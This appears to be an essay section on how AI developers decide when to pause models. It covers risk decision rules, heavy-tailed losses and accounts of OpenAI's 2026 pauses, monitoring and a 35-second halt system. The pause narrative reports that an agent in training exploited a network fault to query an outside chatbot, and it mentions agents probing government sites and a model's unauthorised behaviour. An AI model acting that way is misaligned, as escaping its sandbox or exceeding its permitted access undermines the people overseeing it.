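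Three authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing for themselves, consider this a basic failure. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept, and none described a process for estimating it. They also object that the companies:

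- treat a test result as the model's true ability, though a test can only show a minimum
- make little allowance for tests that miss a dangerous ability
- list the risks they can foresee without estimating the total

Collman and colleagues give persuasion as one example. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of the commitments in its 2025 policy because nobody understood the danger well enough, but in the same policy it promised a compelling case that no substantial threat had gone unexamined. They argue that Anthropic could justify leaving persuasion out if the risk were below some set percentage, but not on the grounds that the risk is poorly understood.

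The best reply is that a company can test a model's capabilities but not the probability of a disaster. Microsoft makes a similar argument in its own framework, where it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science of risk assessment is immature. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about existential risk estimates also support this reply, because a framework built on unreliable numbers could be easier to manipulate than one built on tests. Some of the criticism is also out of date. The review used OpenAI's December 2023 framework. The April 2025 revision, described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, added reports on whether safeguards work, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to judge the residual risk.

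This reply justifies using capability thresholds as triggers, but not leaving out the rest. A company that releases a model after adding safeguards has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, whether or not it has written down a figure. Collman and colleagues ask only that the framework include a process for producing numbers and showing how uncertain they are, not that it contain fixed numbers. They expect people to dispute the numbers, and regard that as the purpose of publishing them.

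### Three decision rules for one assistant

Suppose running the engineering assistant for a year is worth $100 million to its developer and customers, and a catastrophe would cost $20 billion on average, including a value for the lives lost. These dollar figures are invented. The developer estimates the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.2%, with a plausible range of 0.02% to 2%.

Under an expected-loss rule, the developer multiplies probability by cost:

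0.002 × $20 billion = $40 million

This is less than $100 million, so the assistant stays on. The rule would also justify spending up to $20 million a year on a safeguard repair that halved the risk. But the rule adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a benefit to engineering firms can outweigh a danger to people who live next to a chemical plant and never agreed to the risk.

Under a fixed limit, the developer stops if the probability exceeds a set level, whatever the benefits. With a limit of 1% a year, which is very lenient by nuclear standards, the assistant stays on because its estimated risk is a fifth of the limit. A stricter developer would require the whole range of the estimate to be within the limit. The top of the range is 2%, so the estimate would have to fall by half first. A fixed limit is easy to audit, but it is the same for a trivial product as for a life-saving one.

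A precautionary rule gives special weight to irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment has a mild version, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger version used here forbids any step that could cause widespread irreversible harm unless the developer has good evidence that it won't. The assistant passes if tests without safeguards suggest that it could not cause a disaster extending beyond one city, and if only the developer has its weights.

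The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Switching off the assistant could also lead to deaths if it had been finding faults that engineers missed. Limiting the rule to harms from which society could not recover avoids most of this problem, but then the rule gives no guidance about a disaster in a single city.

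### When the rarest losses dominate the average

The expected-loss rule needs an average cost for a catastrophe, and $20 billion was only a guess. In a **heavy-tailed** distribution, such as the one for forest fires, the chance of a loss falls slowly as the loss grows. The table starts from the assistant's 0.2% chance of more than 50 deaths and varies how quickly the chance falls for larger disasters.

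| Each tenfold rise in deaths divides the chance by | Expected deaths a year, if no event can kill more than 1 million | Expected deaths a year, if an event could kill 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 145 | 78,000 |

The largest disaster the assessor considers possible hardly affects the answer in the top row but determines it almost entirely in the bottom row. The probability of a catastrophe is 0.2% in every case, and no AI developer has data that could show which row is right.

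The economist Martin Weitzman made a more general argument in a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change. Suppose that losses follow a bell curve whose width has to be estimated from limited data. The true width could be much greater than the estimate, so an analyst has to combine the curves for all the possible widths. The combined curve has a heavy tail, which makes extreme losses much more likely. Weitzman also assumed that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions the expected loss is infinite, and society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". An analyst can avoid infinity by capping the worst loss, but the result then depends heavily on the cap.

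William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and harm grows without limit as consumption falls to zero, and that people don't behave as if they accepted both conditions. For example, governments could spend far more on detecting asteroids but choose not to. Robert Pindyck showed in the same year that if the harm has a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one. He also pointed out that society faces several possible catastrophes and can't spend nearly everything it has on preventing each.

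The critics are right that nobody should act on an infinite expected loss, but a finite expected loss can still depend heavily on where the cap is set. In the bottom row of the table, raising the cap from a million deaths to 8 billion multiplies the expected loss by more than 500. An assessor can still use the expected-loss rule for harms with a natural limit, such as damage to one plant. For harms without one, the rule is safer for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether the total risk is acceptable.

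### How each rule responds to a breach

Suppose a breach raises the assistant's estimate tenfold, to 2%, and widens the plausible range to between 0.02% and 50%. Nobody yet knows whether anyone copied the weights.

| Rule | Before the breach | After the breach | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Continue: $40 million against $100 million | Stop: $400 million against $100 million | The estimate falls below 0.5% |
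| Fixed limit of 1% | Continue: fivefold margin | Stop: twice the limit | The estimate falls below 1% by a margin that covers the new uncertainty |
| Precaution | Continue: any disaster would be local | Stop: someone may have weights that nobody can recall | Good evidence that nobody copied the weights, or that a thief could not do widespread harm with them |

All three rules require the developer to stop, but they differ on restarting. Under the fixed limit, returning to the old estimate of 0.2% may not be enough. The top of the range was ten times the estimate before the breach and is now 25 times the estimate. If that ratio persisted, the developer would need an estimate below 0.04% to bring the whole range under 1%.

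The expected-loss rule uses only the average risk, so the decision would not have changed if the breach had widened the range without raising the average. But uncertainty matters if the developer can reduce it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the fault was isolated and the annual risk is still 0.2%, and a 10% chance that the fault runs deeper and the risk is 18%. The average is then about 2%, and continuing for a year would lose about $300 million on balance, while stopping for the year would gain nothing. If a month's pause would reveal which case is true, the developer could restart in the safe case and stay closed in the dangerous one, for an expected gain of about $50 million. Even an assessor who cares only about averages should therefore prefer a short pause to continuing or stopping for the whole year.

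### What OpenAI did in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused part of its development in August after the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had done so over safety, and that it had committed in its framework to pausing at that threshold.

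According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs. It also introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause the flagged activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious monitoring alerts is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

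On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold, its highest. The model was on the market with stronger safeguards by 11 September, so reaching that threshold had delayed it by weeks.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its August risk report. That argument holds if the safeguards work, but the report had lowered confidence in some of them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard.

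A second pause came within weeks. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting on 20 September to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route at two independent layers. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* adds that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that frontier models trained without internet access after the restart.

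During this pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI did not give the bar as a number, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

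On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be **safety cases**, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so if the evidence is missing, the run should not continue, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

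OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. According to 日本時事新聞, a model now needs a safety review of both its behaviour and its safeguards before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI says that during research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also stops the output if the control system goes down, which is a sensible default. On 20 September, however, most of the delay came between the first human check and the halt. A faster switch doesn't shorten the time people take to decide to use it, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than the 35-second shutdown.

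### Fixed triggers or judgement

A trigger fixed in advance protects a decision from pressure when a launch date is close and the evidence is ambiguous. Pilots, for example, are supposed to abandon a landing and try again if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up at a set height. The Flight Safety Foundation found that crews do so in only about 3% of such cases. Nearly all the others land safely, which leads crews to think the trigger is too cautious. A written rule is therefore weak if the people under pressure apply it themselves and nothing happens when they don't.

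Staff can use their judgement to respond to events nobody foresaw. OpenAI's capability thresholds didn't cover an agent using a network fault to ask a chatbot for help, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because staff disliked its behaviour. But a company can also use judgement to talk itself into continuing. A reasonable compromise is to let staff stop earlier than the trigger requires, but to require approval from someone with no stake in the launch before they continue past it.

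Fixed triggers also fail if the company can rewrite them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds. The April 2025 version already allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Collman and colleagues complain that Anthropic removed a promise, which no other company had made, to plan its finances for a possible pause. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to stop training whenever its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that stopping would not help if competitors carried on.

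OpenAI's reason for revising the framework is that most of it dates from 2023, when the dangers were theoretical. It wants rules that cover training as well as release, and the changes it announced in August, such as wider monitoring and earlier safeguards, were stricter than what they replaced. This is a good reason, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, and rules designed mainly around release were unlikely to prevent it.

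Readers can't tell from the timing alone whether a company has improved a rule or escaped it. They could tell more easily if the company kept applying the old threshold to models already in training, used the new one only for later models, and published any case where the two led to different decisions. Anthropic's argument about competitors is harder to accept as a reason for rewriting a limit, because it concerns marginal risk, while a limit applies to absolute risk.

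### Stopping too readily and stopping too late

Each day that a false alarm shuts down the assistant costs its users about $270,000. A monitor that causes one such day a week costs about $14 million a year. That is worth paying if the monitor would prevent half of all catastrophes, saving an expected $20 million. At three false alarms a week, the cost rises to $43 million, and the monitor costs more than it saves. Staff who face that many alarms may also start to ignore them.

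Pauses also have less visible drawbacks. They can stop safety research along with everything else, which is why OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first. Monitoring takes computing power that has other uses and was already scarce. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to preserve capacity.

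In the example, stopping too late costs far more than stopping unnecessarily. If the assistant has the deeper fault, each extra month of use carries about a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe, or an expected loss of about $330 million. An unnecessary month's pause costs only about $5 million, after subtracting the ordinary risk it avoids. The pause is therefore worth it if the chance of the deeper fault is more than about 1.5%.

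This comparison leaves out competitors, who may use the month to get ahead with weaker safeguards. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers, though agreement may be difficult. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. A shared pause would reduce that pressure, but each developer would still need a way to check that the others had stopped.
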